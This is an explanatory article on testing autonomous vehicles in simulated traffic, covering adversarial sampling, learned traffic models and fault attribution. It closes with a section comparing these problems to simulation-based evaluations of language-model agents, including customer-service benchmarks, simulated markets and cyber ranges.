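4. **Change its behavior.** The solver draws this vehicle's maneuver from a mixture of its natural behavior and a distribution that favors likely and dangerous maneuvers. The other vehicles still drive naturally. The traffic is now a *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*.
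5. **Correct the result.** If the run ends in a crash, it counts according to its weight.

The next table shows steps 2 to 5 for an invented vehicle in the next lane, with the two parts of the mixture equally large.

| Maneuver | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Product | Probability in the test | Factor in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2.0 |
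| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.334 | 0.003 |

The vehicle now cuts in about one time in three instead of one in a thousand, and a crash that follows gets much less weight in the estimate.

Every driver who behaves naturally contributes a factor of exactly 1. In a run with 20 drivers, 200 steps and five critical moments, only five of the 4,000 factors differ from 1. The variance therefore depends on the number of critical moments, and adding a hundred vehicles on distant streets does not increase it.

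In exchange, the method brings back a milder form of a restriction in Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's method for the T-junction, which allowed only one driver to be disturbed at a time. Here the other drivers can still misbehave at the same time, but only as often as they would in natural traffic. The score covers only crashes between the car under test and the vehicle being scored. Like the distance reward in adaptive stress testing, it does not rise when a truck hides a second vehicle, so the test does not make the truck's part in such a crash more common.

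### Training only on critical moments

The scoring method uses a formula to set how strongly to favor each dangerous maneuver. *Dense reinforcement learning*, which Feng, Liu and others published in *Nature* in 2023, trains neural networks to do this instead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty here because critical events are so rare in the training data, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful steps and keeps the critical ones, such as the moments around another driver running a red light. Under the idealized assumptions of Liu and Feng's earlier analysis, if only three of a run's 1,000 decisions affect whether the car crashes, removing the other 997 would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 333.

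The researchers tested the method with real autonomous vehicles in virtual traffic, according to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*. They used two closed tracks in Michigan, Mcity, which imitates city streets, and a highway track at the American Center for Mobility. The virtual vehicles let them test a physical car in traffic without coordinating several other physical cars.

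Michigan Engineering gives several figures for how much faster this is. The headline says that the system cuts time and cost by a factor of a thousand. The text says that it speeds up testing by thousands of times and reduces the miles required by 99.99%, which would be a factor of 10,000. The saving is also larger for a safer car.

### Isolated scenarios compared with full traffic

The Michigan researchers have since built this kind of traffic into a two-part safety assessment. Liu and colleagues describe the first part as a simplified case of the second, so the assessment comes close to directly comparing simplified scenarios with a full environment.

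| | Behavioral Competency Test | Driving Intelligence Test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One encounter | A full lap of a small road network |
| Other road users | None or one | Many |
| Choice of situations | Spread over several levels of difficulty | Arise from the traffic |
| Result | Pass or fail for each skill | Estimated crashes per mile |

In the first part, the tester varies a few numbers in each scenario. For a cut-in, these are the gap and the relative speed when the other vehicle starts to change lanes. That vehicle keeps a constant speed and does not react to the car under test. The tester excludes trivial cases and unavoidable collisions, then samples the harder remaining cases more densely. A car passes if it avoids a collision in every case.

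This gives 95% confidence that the car has the skill. The calculation assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The result applies only to the scenario as defined, so it does not cover a cut-in with another car close behind.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They gave it the true positions of other road users, bypassing its perception software. For the second part, they used TeraSim, their open-source traffic simulator, with a model of the Mcity track that includes six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

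Autoware passed the isolated test for 6 of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs and vehicles drifting into its lane from the opposite direction in 71%. In the traffic test, it drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. That is about a thousand times the rate of 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

Autoware was the only system to take both parts, and it did badly in both, so no system did well in the first part and badly in the second. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases it faced on the physical track, covering two skills, but it did not take the traffic test. The study therefore cannot show how many dangerous systems an isolated test would approve.

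Autoware's crash rate was also easy to estimate in the traffic test because Autoware had a crash about every 330 miles. Monte Carlo simulation would need about 32,000 miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. The faster method would matter most for a car as safe as a human driver, for which Monte Carlo simulation would need about 32 million miles.

Individual faults give some indication of what the isolated scenarios missed. Liu and colleagues describe three that they found in traffic:

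- In a small roundabout, a vehicle entering slightly too far made Autoware plan a new path and then get stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- When it had the right of way, Autoware did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. This led to several crashes.
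- While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the intersection for a vehicle on the crossing road. It had predicted that the vehicle would drive through, although that vehicle had a red light.

The isolated test did find the second fault, or something very close to it. When a vehicle merged into a roundabout in front of Autoware, 46% of runs ended in a collision. In most of these, Autoware reacted within 1.5 seconds but hardly braked.

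The other two faults made the car stop without hitting anything. Most of the isolated scenarios end once a collision has happened or is no longer possible, and a car fails only if it collides, so a car stuck in a roundabout could pass. Changing the definition of failure and letting the run continue might have revealed the first fault without more traffic. To reveal the third, the tester would also have needed to combine a traffic light with a crossing vehicle, because the isolated traffic-light scenario varies only the time at which the light changes.

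Each fault, as described, involves only one other vehicle. As in the Apollo experiments, the traffic may have mattered mainly because it put that vehicle in a position nobody had thought to test.

Autoware's successes suggest that isolated tests can mislead in another way. It passed the cut-in test without a collision but overreacted in 81% of cases. Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes. The isolated scenario has no vehicle behind, so braking too hard cannot cause a rear-end crash there. The traffic test did record rear-end crashes, but the researchers classified crashes by type of impact and speed, so the results do not show whether this overreaction caused any of them.

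### How can a missed vehicle hide a failure?

The solver calculates criticality before the car under test has reacted to a maneuver, so it has to estimate whether the maneuver would lead to a crash. For this estimate, Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the car. If the car handles some situation worse than the model does, the solver can overlook the vehicle that is about to expose a fault.

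For example, Autoware would not slow down for a driver who is about to merge aggressively when Autoware has the right of way. If the stand-in does slow down, the merge appears harmless and the solver gives that driver a low score. The Michigan tests found this fault anyway, but they might have missed a rarer one.

A solver that never sampled maneuvers it classified as harmless would never find such a failure. Mixing in natural behavior avoids this and keeps the estimate unbiased, though an unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time.

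In the earlier red-light example, the tester made a driver run the light in half of all runs. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes a crash in one in 50,000 ordinary encounters, where nobody runs the light. The true failure probability is now 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice what it was. About 500 of 1,000 runs are ordinary encounters, so the chance of seeing the new crash is only 1%. If 100 testers each repeat the experiment, about 99 will underestimate the failure probability by half, with estimates near 2 × 10⁻⁵. About one will see the unexpected crash, which has a weight of 2, and get an estimate about fifty times too high. The average of the 100 estimates is correct.

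The 99 testers would also have little reason to doubt their results, which agree closely. The pendulum experiment by Delecki and colleagues shows the same problem. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread between trials of only about 5 percentage points. Monte Carlo estimates varied far more.

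Dense reinforcement learning could make this kind of error harder to correct. If the researchers wrongly label a moment as uneventful, they remove it from the training data, and the network never learns that it was dangerous.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, train a model on a stand-in for the real system to predict which starting states lead to failure, then try to correct its predictions during testing using results from the real system. Because failures are so rare, such a model tends either to miss many dangerous states or to flag many safe ones.

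As a safeguard, Yang and colleagues draw a fixed share of starting states from their natural distribution, whatever the model predicts. Given unlimited tests, this is certain to reach every possible failure, but it can be very slow. If the share is 10%, a state the model doesn't flag comes up a tenth as often as in natural sampling, so finding a failure there takes about ten times as many runs as ordinary Monte Carlo simulation.

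## Are the failures found realistic, and is the system at fault?

A solver that controls the other actors can make them do things no person would do. A simulated pedestrian can sprint into the side of a stationary car, or a driver can swerve across three lanes to hit the car under test. Before changing the software because of a simulated crash, an engineer has to check whether people could behave this way, whether the system could have avoided the crash, and whether the crash is an artifact of the simulator.

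A simulated crash can be realistic without being the fault of the system under test. For example, the system's car may be stationary when another car drives into the back of it, as happens on real roads.

The disturbance model is supposed to determine whether behavior is realistic. For one pedestrian, a bell curve of accelerations may be good enough. But nobody can specify by hand how twenty drivers respond to each other, so researchers try to learn it from recordings.

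### Traffic models learned from recordings

A learned traffic model takes a map and the recent positions, headings and speeds of all the vehicles in a scene, and predicts several possible futures for each vehicle, with probabilities. A driver approaching a junction might have a 70% chance of continuing, a 20% chance of slowing down to yield and a 10% chance of turning. The simulator draws one future for each vehicle, moves all the vehicles forward a short step, and feeds their new positions back into the model. The inputs include the car under test, so the other vehicles react to what it does.

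Waymo runs a public competition for these models, the Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants see one second of a recorded scene and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the real continuation is, given the spread of those versions. If a real car sped up to 12 m/s and eight of the versions have it at about that speed, the recorded speed has a likelihood of roughly one in four. According to *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the challenge compares distributions of motion, interactions between road users, and map-related features.

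A model can do well on such measures and still simulate dangerous moments poorly, because those moments take up only a small part of most trajectories. Hu and colleagues tested SMART, which had the best reported results on most of the challenge's metrics. It divides motion into short standard movements and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. At an intersection where other vehicles partly blocked drivers' views, SMART's predicted positions were off by only 0.94 meters on average. But it poorly reproduced how long drivers spent adjusting their speed in response to each other. On a scale where zero means that the simulated and real distributions are identical, the mismatch was 0.53, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for the other four measures of interaction.

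In these scenes their own model did better on all five measures, with the largest relative gain on the time spent adjusting speed. The mismatch in estimated time to collision after the adjustment fell only from 0.154 to 0.144. Their headline figures are higher, with reductions of 40% to 87% across the five measures. The model ignores vehicles that the simulated driver could not see, and it receives extra rewards during training for realistic interactions. Those rewards use the same five measures as the evaluation, so some of the improvement is to be expected. SMART also ran with placeholder map data, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

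### Why does normal driving say little about crashes?

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no crashes to learn from. A thousand hours of driving at 20 miles per hour covers 20,000 miles. Even if the recordings also follow ten other vehicles the whole way, the total is 220,000 miles. American vehicles average one crash in about 530,000 miles, so the recordings would contain 0.4 crashes on average.

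The model still assigns some probability to dangerous maneuvers, but it has extrapolated that probability from safe driving. Two models could match the recordings equally well yet differ by a factor of a thousand in how often a driver pulls out in front of someone. The competition might not reveal the difference, because its recordings are also almost all of safe driving.

One remedy is to add data from human crashes. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network only on risky situations, each described by seven numbers giving the relative position, heading and speeds of two vehicles. An ordinary traffic model drives the other vehicles until the program detects a risk. The program then adjusts the model so that its predictions resemble the crash data. Lu, Wang and colleagues report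 more varied scenarios than earlier methods produced.

Crash records show what people do before a crash, but not how often drivers in the same position avoid one. In this method, the rule for switching to risky behavior largely determines how often that behavior occurs. To estimate a failure probability, a tester still has to calibrate that frequency, as the Michigan researchers did by matching simulated human errors to crash statistics.

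### Steering realistic traffic toward a crash

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned traffic model to search for crashes while keeping the traffic close to normal. Its method, E², builds on a *diffusion model*, which has learned to remove random noise added to recorded trajectories. To generate a scene, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps until it has plausible trajectories for all the vehicles at once. At each step, a solver nudges the unfinished trajectories.

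Leaving out an optional term, the solver tries to minimize

J(u) = average of [Φ(x₀) + λ ∫ ½ (‖uₜ‖ / g(t))² dt]

Here x₀ is the finished scene, and Φ(x₀) is lower when that scene is closer to a crash. The nudge at step t is uₜ, and g(t) measures how much randomness the model itself adds at that step. A nudge therefore adds little penalty if it is small compared with that randomness. The tester sets λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from normal traffic.

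The average of the integral equals the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the steered and the normal traffic:

KL = average over steered scenes of log(probability when steered / normal probability)

If the solver produces only scenes that normally occur once in a thousand, without changing their relative frequencies, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For scenes that occur once in a million, it is about 13.8. Steering toward the rarer scenes is worthwhile only if it lowers Φ by more than about 6.9λ.

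In crowded scenes, this divergence penalty has an advantage over adaptive stress testing because vehicles that the solver does not nudge add nothing to the penalty. In adaptive stress testing, every bystander makes each complete trajectory less probable, even if the solver leaves that bystander alone.

E² nudges only a few vehicles toward a crash and chooses them as follows.

1. **Find vehicles that could collide.** The solver runs the scene without steering and calculates how soon each pair of vehicles would collide. It looks for groups in which every pair is at risk, then picks the vehicles that appear most often in the riskiest groups.
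2. **Remove unsuitable ones.** A small language model rejects vehicles that are off the road, parked without blocking anything, or on a route that does not conflict with that of the car under test.
3. **Plan a chain of events.** A distant vehicle disturbs another, which disturbs one near the car under test. Only the nearest vehicle interacts directly with the car. If no such chain is physically possible, the solver uses just the nearby vehicles.
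4. **Generate the scene.** The solver blends a rough version of this plan into the half-finished scene and nudges the chosen vehicles toward a crash. It also nudges all the vehicles to stay on the road and move in physically possible ways.

The chain could produce failures that a reward for getting close to the car would miss, such as one that starts with a vehicle far ahead. Guo and colleagues do not count how many of their crashes needed the chain.

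The solver does not minimize J exactly. It computes the nudges from a fixed formula, with a setting for how hard to push toward a crash, and the divergence grows with that setting. The divergence formula covers only the nudges, so it leaves out the blending in the fourth step.

The researchers compared E² with five earlier methods (CTG, STRIVE, Safe-Sim-opt, DiffScene and CCDiff) on scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. The realism score measures how closely statistics of the simulated vehicles' motion match those of real vehicles, and higher is better.

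| Method | Runs with a crash | Realism score | Runs in which a vehicle left the road | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% | 4.1 m/s |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% | 7.0 m/s |
| Safe-Sim-opt | 37.1% | 0.74 | 0.26% | 17.6 m/s |
| DiffScene | 31.4% | 0.73 | 0.38% | 26.1 m/s |
| CCDiff | 39.9% | 0.70 | 4.11% | 33.1 m/s |
| E² | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% | 4.7 m/s |

E² found the most crashes, and the only method with a clearly better realism score found hardly any. On nuPlan, a second collection of recordings, E² without retraining produced crashes in 78.6% of runs, compared with 57.1% for Safe-Sim-opt, and again had the better realism score. Guo and colleagues treat high impact speeds in the nuScenes results as a sign of unrealistic crashes, but their own method's crashes on nuPlan had an average impact speed of 21.8 m/s (49 miles per hour).

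The realism score summarizes many movements, so one absurd maneuver among many ordinary ones may barely change it. The score also doesn't measure how often a crash would happen, and the crash rates measure only how often the search succeeded. The driving programs under test were fairly simple, including a lane-following planner and the same Intelligent Driver Model used at the crosswalk.

Guo and colleagues did not check who was at fault, but one result suggests that the lane-following planner could have avoided some of the crashes. After they trained it on the generated scenes, it crashed 30% to 37.5% less often in scenes not used in training. Its average acceleration also fell in those scenes, so it may have avoided crashes partly by driving more cautiously.

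### Which crashes could the car have avoided?

Adaptive stress testing gives the same reward for a collision no matter who caused it. If the car usually stops in time, the easiest collision to produce may be a pedestrian walking into the stopped car. Once the solver has found this collision, the reward does little to steer it toward other kinds, because repeating the same one earns just as much. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* by changing the reward in two ways, which they tested separately.

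To find crashes that were the car's fault, they used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everyone followed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance. For a car traveling at speed v₁ behind something moving in the same direction at speed v₂, it is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle in front can brake at up to B.

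Corso and colleagues set the response time ρ to zero, because their simulated car responds instantly, and b to 6.9 m/s². At 11.2 m/s, the car then needs 9.1 meters to stop for a stationary obstacle. With a response time of one second and their value of 0.98 m/s² for a, it would need about 22.5 meters. The choice of response time can therefore determine whether the car is to blame.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when the gap is too short both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which gap became too short last. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the car has behaved properly as long as it did not move sideways toward the pedestrian.

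The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the fraction of time steps in which the car responded improperly exceeds a threshold that the tester can choose. If a run ends without such a failure, the penalty depends on this fraction instead of the distance to the pedestrian. The printed formula gives a larger penalty for more improper steps, but the explanation implies that the solver should search for them, so the sign is probably a mistake.

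The researchers trained one solver with each reward and drew 1,000 runs from each solver. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most collisions for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors made the car fail to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

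The second change rewards the solver for finding failures that differ from earlier ones. It divides each trajectory into n segments, finds the average position in each, and calculates

D = (1/n) × (distance between the first pair of positions + … + distance between the last pair)

If two paths each have four segments and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 2 meters, D is 2 meters. A failure's reward is proportional to its average D from the best failures found so far.

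Corso and colleagues tested this with two cars and two pedestrians. Each search returned 25 failures, where a failure meant that two road users came too close together.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for differences |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

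In all 25 failures from the original search, a pedestrian moved toward a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, 10 of the 25 failures may reveal faults in the driving software, but the pedestrian still caused the other 15. Combining the new reward with the responsibility rules might have removed those 15, but the researchers left that to future work.

The responsibility rules apply to the car's behavior only once the situation is already dangerous. They don't cover whether it should have slowed down earlier, as a careful driver might near a group of children. A filter based on traffic law could be even more misleading. A tester who discarded every crash in which the other person broke a rule would discard the fatal crash in Tempe, because the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber reported that a later version of its software would have stopped in time.

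### Making the other drivers behave reasonably

A tester can prevent the other vehicles from causing most crashes, rather than judging the crashes afterward. In one test from the earlier DoppelTest experiments, scripted vehicles caused every collision, which shows why this may be necessary. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lets the other vehicles choose their maneuvers during the run, within rules meant to leave the car under test enough time to respond.

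For example, another vehicle may brake or change lanes in front of the car only if it is at least 30 meters away, and it must signal and obey traffic lights. Among the allowed maneuvers, it prefers one that crosses the car's expected path. It then adjusts its speed to let the car pass, to get ahead of the car, or to reach the same place at the same time. A genetic algorithm selects each vehicle's strategy, along with the starting positions, speeds, traffic lights and weather.

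Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 with all its modules running, including perception. They gave each method 12 hours per run and repeated every run five times. The table shows the average results on a straight four-lane road. Violations include collisions, crossing illegal lines, running red lights and failing to reach the destination.

| Method | Violations | Caused by Apollo | Share caused by Apollo |
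|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 246 | 37 | 15% |
| AutoFuzz | 161 | 28 | 17% |
| CRISCO | 138 | 67 | 49% |
| BehAVExplor | 102 | 76 | 74% |
| DynNPC | 190 | 153 | 81% |

AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations, but DynNPC found four times as many violations caused by Apollo. At an intersection with traffic lights, Apollo caused 82% of the violations that DynNPC found, compared with 14% to 56% for the other methods tested there.

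These shares depend on how blame is assigned. The researchers used a language-model diagnosis tool and a tool that traces the causes of collisions, along with manual checks. A diagnostic error would change the results, and the same rules of reasonable driving that shape the traffic may also influence the judgment of fault.

The main tests had at most four vehicles and no pedestrians. DynNPC found 20 kinds of violation caused by Apollo, 12 of them collisions. As described, five of those 12 involve two other vehicles. In one, two vehicles collide ahead of Apollo and stop far enough away for it to brake. Apollo perceives them as a single obstacle in the next lane, does not detect that one is blocking its own lane, and hits that vehicle. In a later test at a roundabout in the CARLA simulator, with up to eight vehicles, Apollo again caused 82% of the violations.

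### Collisions that the simulator misses

A crash can also result from a fault in the simulator. If crude physics caused the crash, a tester can often find out by repeating the run in a more detailed simulator. It is harder to notice when a simulator misses a real crash, because a tester has little reason to repeat a run that appears safe.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ICSFuzz*, found that CARLA's collision detector, which signals to the testing program when two objects touch, sometimes misses collisions. In one example, the corner of a car hits a bicycle's rear wheel and knocks the bicycle over, but the detector reports nothing.

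ICSFuzz starts from collisions that the detector reports and changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps. After each run, it separately checks whether the three-dimensional boxes around the two objects overlapped. If the boxes overlapped by more than a set amount but the detector reported no collision, ICSFuzz records a missed collision.

In 36 hours it found 473 missed collisions of ten types, involving cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Fu and colleagues gave the same check to DriveFuzz, an existing program for testing driving software, which found 12 of three types in the same time. CARLA's developers confirmed all the missed collisions and had fixed some of them.

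The detector was generally most likely to miss glancing contacts. In lane-change tests, it missed about 15% of collisions at the widest angles but less than 1% of those where the car was heading almost straight. These figures come from a search for missed collisions, so an ordinary test might miss a different share.

When a collision goes undetected, the solver receives the penalty for a safe run and learns to avoid the disturbances that caused it. An estimate of the failure probability will also leave the collision out. Checking the recorded positions for overlap, as ICSFuzz does, catches many of these errors, but the threshold matters because a box around a cyclist also contains empty space, so it can overlap another box without any contact.

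### When a filter is too strict

Every rule that excludes absurd behavior also shrinks S, the set of trajectories that the simulator can produce. Lu and colleagues measured this effect by varying the distance at which DynNPC's vehicles may brake, accelerate or change lanes near the car. The table gives averages per 12-hour run over the straight road and the intersection.

| Minimum distance | Violations | Caused by Apollo | Share caused by Apollo | Kinds caused by Apollo |
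|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | 405 | 142 | 35% | 7.0 |
| 30 meters | 138 | 117 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 40 meters | 83 | 79 | 95% | 5.5 |

(The main results imply about 112 violations caused by Apollo at 30 meters, not 117, but the pattern is the same.)

At 40 meters, nearly every violation was Apollo's fault, so an engineer would waste little time on false alarms. But the search found only about half as many violations caused by Apollo as it did at 20 meters. At 25 miles per hour, a car takes 3.6 seconds to cover 40 meters, and real drivers often change lanes with less room than that. A simulator that forbids such lane changes cannot show how Apollo handles them.

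Three kinds of violation appeared at 20 and 30 meters but not at 40. In one of them, Apollo turns right into traffic and misjudges a slow vehicle behind a fast one. Chance may explain some of these differences, since each setting had only five runs on each type of road. But with the looser 20-meter rule, the search found fewer kinds of violation than at 30 meters, which Lu and colleagues attribute to aggressive traffic repeatedly causing similar violations.

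A filter can also restrict the number of actors. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver to cause crashes on a two-lane highway and rewards it only for *valid* ones. A crash is invalid if the other vehicle cut in or braked too close to the car under test, or accelerated into it from behind. By also searching over starting positions and speeds, *Dynasto* found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained solver alone.

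These rules come from scenarios in ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving on highways. It defines 24 critical scenarios, 21 of which have two vehicles. Humeniuk and colleagues use four of those 21, and their simulator contains only the car under test and one other vehicle. The rules would be harder to apply with a third vehicle. A driver who brakes too close to the car under test may be reacting to another driver who has just cut in ahead, so the maneuver could be reasonable even though it is invalid under the rule.

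The definition of a valid crash also depends on how quickly the car should react. Dynasto assumes 0.2 seconds, so if both vehicles are traveling at 20 m/s, the minimum safe distance is 9 meters. With a reaction time of one second, closer to that of a human driver, it would be 25 meters. If the other vehicle cuts in 15 meters ahead and brakes, the resulting crash is valid with the 0.2-second reaction time but invalid with the one-second reaction time.

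A tester could leave the rules out of the search and use them only to sort the crashes afterward. An engineer could still examine a rejected crash if a rule proved too strict. But the solver would spend much of its time on crashes the car could not have avoided, and someone would have to review them. At DynNPC's 20-meter setting, about 263 violations per run were not Apollo's fault. If each took five minutes to review, that would take about 22 hours for every 12 hours of simulation.

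## Does the same problem arise in tests of language-model agents?

A language model working as a software agent reads a request, uses tools such as a customer database or a command line, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of time. Developers also test these agents in simulations, often with few or no other parties. Like a simulated crosswalk with one pedestrian, these tests can miss rare failures that occur only when more parties are present.

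The agent is the system under test, and the other actors are the people and programs it deals with.

| Setting | Other actors | What they can do | Common simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Customers | Write messages, sometimes change a shared system | One cooperative simulated customer |
| Online market | Sellers and other buyers | Make offers, set prices, advertise | Few sellers to choose from |
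| Computer network under attack | Defenders | Watch for intruders, fix weaknesses, block access | No defenders |
| Many agents at work at once | Copies of the agent | Exchange messages, divide up work | Each agent alone |

In tests of language-model agents, the other actors mostly write rather than move as cars and pedestrians do. Six numbers described everything the environment could do in one step at the crosswalk, but a customer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could in principle write 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages, though nearly all would be nonsense.

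### Simulated customers

Researchers often test customer-service agents with τ-bench, a set of 165 tasks for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what to ask for. The agent talks to this customer and changes bookings or orders in a database, within the company's policies. A program then scores the run, mainly by checking whether the database ended up in the expected state.

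Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people who played the same roles, and kept the agent, tasks and scoring the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most favorable one. Switching from people to that simulator would cut the measured failure rate from 36.4% to 22.2%.

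The number of actors was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from their behavior. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite. For GPT-4o, one of the simulators, the figures were 1% and 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. An agent tested on them rarely deals with a vague or annoyed customer.

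A poor simulator can also cause failures that people would not. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. These failures resemble the false collisions that replayed cars cause in traffic simulations.

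The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by about three points, so chance may explain some of the gap.

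Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The researchers conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

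The way the hardest tasks were chosen may partly explain their result. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably scored zero by chance. Repeating the hardest tasks with the same simulated customer would also have raised their score. Chance doesn't readily explain the drop on the moderate tasks, but each level of difficulty had only three tasks.

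Simulated customers do not always follow their instructions either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent, and reports that the customer broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of the runs counted as successes. Some of those successes may have depended on the customer's mistake.

Another problem is that a satisfactory phone call with an airline is much harder to define than a collision between two cars. When Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had done what they wanted, the participants said it had in 70.6% of the runs that the program had scored as failures. They also judged a third of the runs it had scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

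### Markets with many sellers

A shopping agent that chooses well among three restaurants may choose badly among a hundred. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market built to study such effects, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by a language-model agent. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, and accept and pay for an offer.

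The researchers measured how well each customer did by

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, buying the right meal for $18 gives a utility of $40 − $18 = $22, and buying the wrong one for the same price gives −$18.

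Showing the agents more search results led them to make worse choices. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A test with three options would therefore have overstated how well these agents shop in a large market. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the size of the drop may be different for them.

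The experiment varied how many businesses the agents saw but kept the market the same size, so it does not measure the effect of adding agents to a market. Most models also contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so the harm seems to come more from picking the wrong ones than from having too many conversations.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in one setting GPT-4.1 chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third. This fault can't appear in a test with one seller, but three sellers are enough to reveal it, much as two cars were enough to reproduce the Apollo faults.

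### Networks without defenders

To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, governments and AI companies let it attack a *cyber range*, a simulated network of computers with built-in weaknesses. The dangerous outcome is a successful attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder.

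AISI says these ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that the attacker is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but in July it still described its ranges as lacking defenders.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of defenders by running the same attacks with and without them. Both the attackers and the defenders were language-model agents.

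| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | Attacker captured every target | None, with the best defensive arrangement |
| 30 computers | Attacker captured every target | None, with the best defensive arrangement |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 computers taken over | None |
| Company network, strong defender | 11 of 13 taken over | 45% fewer, and progress three times slower |
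| Company network, weaker defender | 11 of 13 taken over | 11 of 13 |

In the last row, the weaker defender detected the attacker ten times faster than the strong one did. But it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker got as far as it would have with no defender. The result of a simulation depends on what the defender does, so just including one is not enough. The attacks on the first two networks lasted only an hour, and a more patient attacker might have succeeded. Most of the researchers work for a security company or for the supplier of two of the networks, so they may have a commercial interest in the results.

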